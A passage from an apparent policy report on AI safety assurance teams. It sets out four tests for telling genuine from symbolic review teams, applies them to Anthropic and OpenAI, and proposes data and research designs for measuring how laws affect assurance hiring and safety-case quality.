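### Four tests of real assurance

The histories of these three fields suggest four ways to tell an assurance team from a symbolic one.

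| Test | What to ask | What a symbolic team looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Technical competence | Could the staff tell a sound argument from a well-written one? | Reviewers confirm that every section is there but cannot judge whether the tests measure the danger |
| Access | Do the staff see raw results, failed tests and unresolved problems while there is still time to act? | Reviewers get a polished draft just before launch |
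| Independence | Can the staff reject an argument without putting their pay or promotion at risk? | Reviewers answer to the person who wants the launch |
| A record of changing decisions | What did the company do differently because of these staff? | Every review ends in approval, and nobody can name a change that followed |

A team needs to do reasonably well on all four. QinetiQ was formally independent but still did not expose the unfinished work on the Nimrod. A brilliant reviewer who sees only the final draft may find errors too late to get them fixed.

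Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team does well on competence and access, judging by its review of the pilot report. It is only partly independent, and its known effects are changes to reports and training, not cancelled launches. Anthropic's compliance officer in Dublin could be independent and well informed but unable to judge a technical argument. The post would then help meet legal duties but would not provide assurance that the model is safe. OpenAI's dissent reports probably come from competent people, but too little is public to judge those people on the other three tests.

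The record of decisions is the easiest test to misread, because a strong team may have few refusals. It is fairer to count the changes reviewers asked for, the changes they got, and the launches they stopped.

### What data would settle the question?

The most direct evidence is the written justification a manager usually has to give before a company advertises a post. If a developer gave an independent researcher these requests from 2023 onwards, sorted by type of work, the researcher could see how often managers cited a law, the company's framework, a new model, an incident or a customer. Managers sometimes give whichever reason is most likely to get funding, so the researcher would also need the dates of the requests.

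Monthly staff numbers by function would let researchers compare companies that a law covers with companies it exempts. Suppose that in the year a law takes effect, assurance staff rise from 4 to 10 per 1,000 employees at covered companies and from 2 to 5 at exempt ones. The law's estimated effect is then the difference between the two increases, 3 per 1,000. With so few companies, the estimate would be rough. It would probably also be too high, because the covered companies tend to have the most capable models and would have hired more people anyway.

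Another test is whether hiring slows when an expected legal duty is cancelled. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, so any assurance hiring prompted by that bill should have slowed soon afterwards. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling team is hard to trace after 2024, which is consistent with a slowdown, but a reorganisation could also explain it. Congress could create a second test by overriding the Illinois audit requirement before the audits begin.

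Researchers could test whether practice improves safety cases by grading a company's successive documents without knowing their order. Anthropic has published enough risk reports since October 2025 for an outsider to try this now, although the dates and model names would be hard to hide. Graders could count unsupported claims, undefined terms and missing hazards in each report. If these flaws became rarer at Anthropic, which wrote its first report voluntarily, but not at companies that began writing because of a law, the sceptics' case would be much stronger. Stelling and colleagues' scores from December 2025 would serve as a baseline for company frameworks, since they date from just before California's law took effect.
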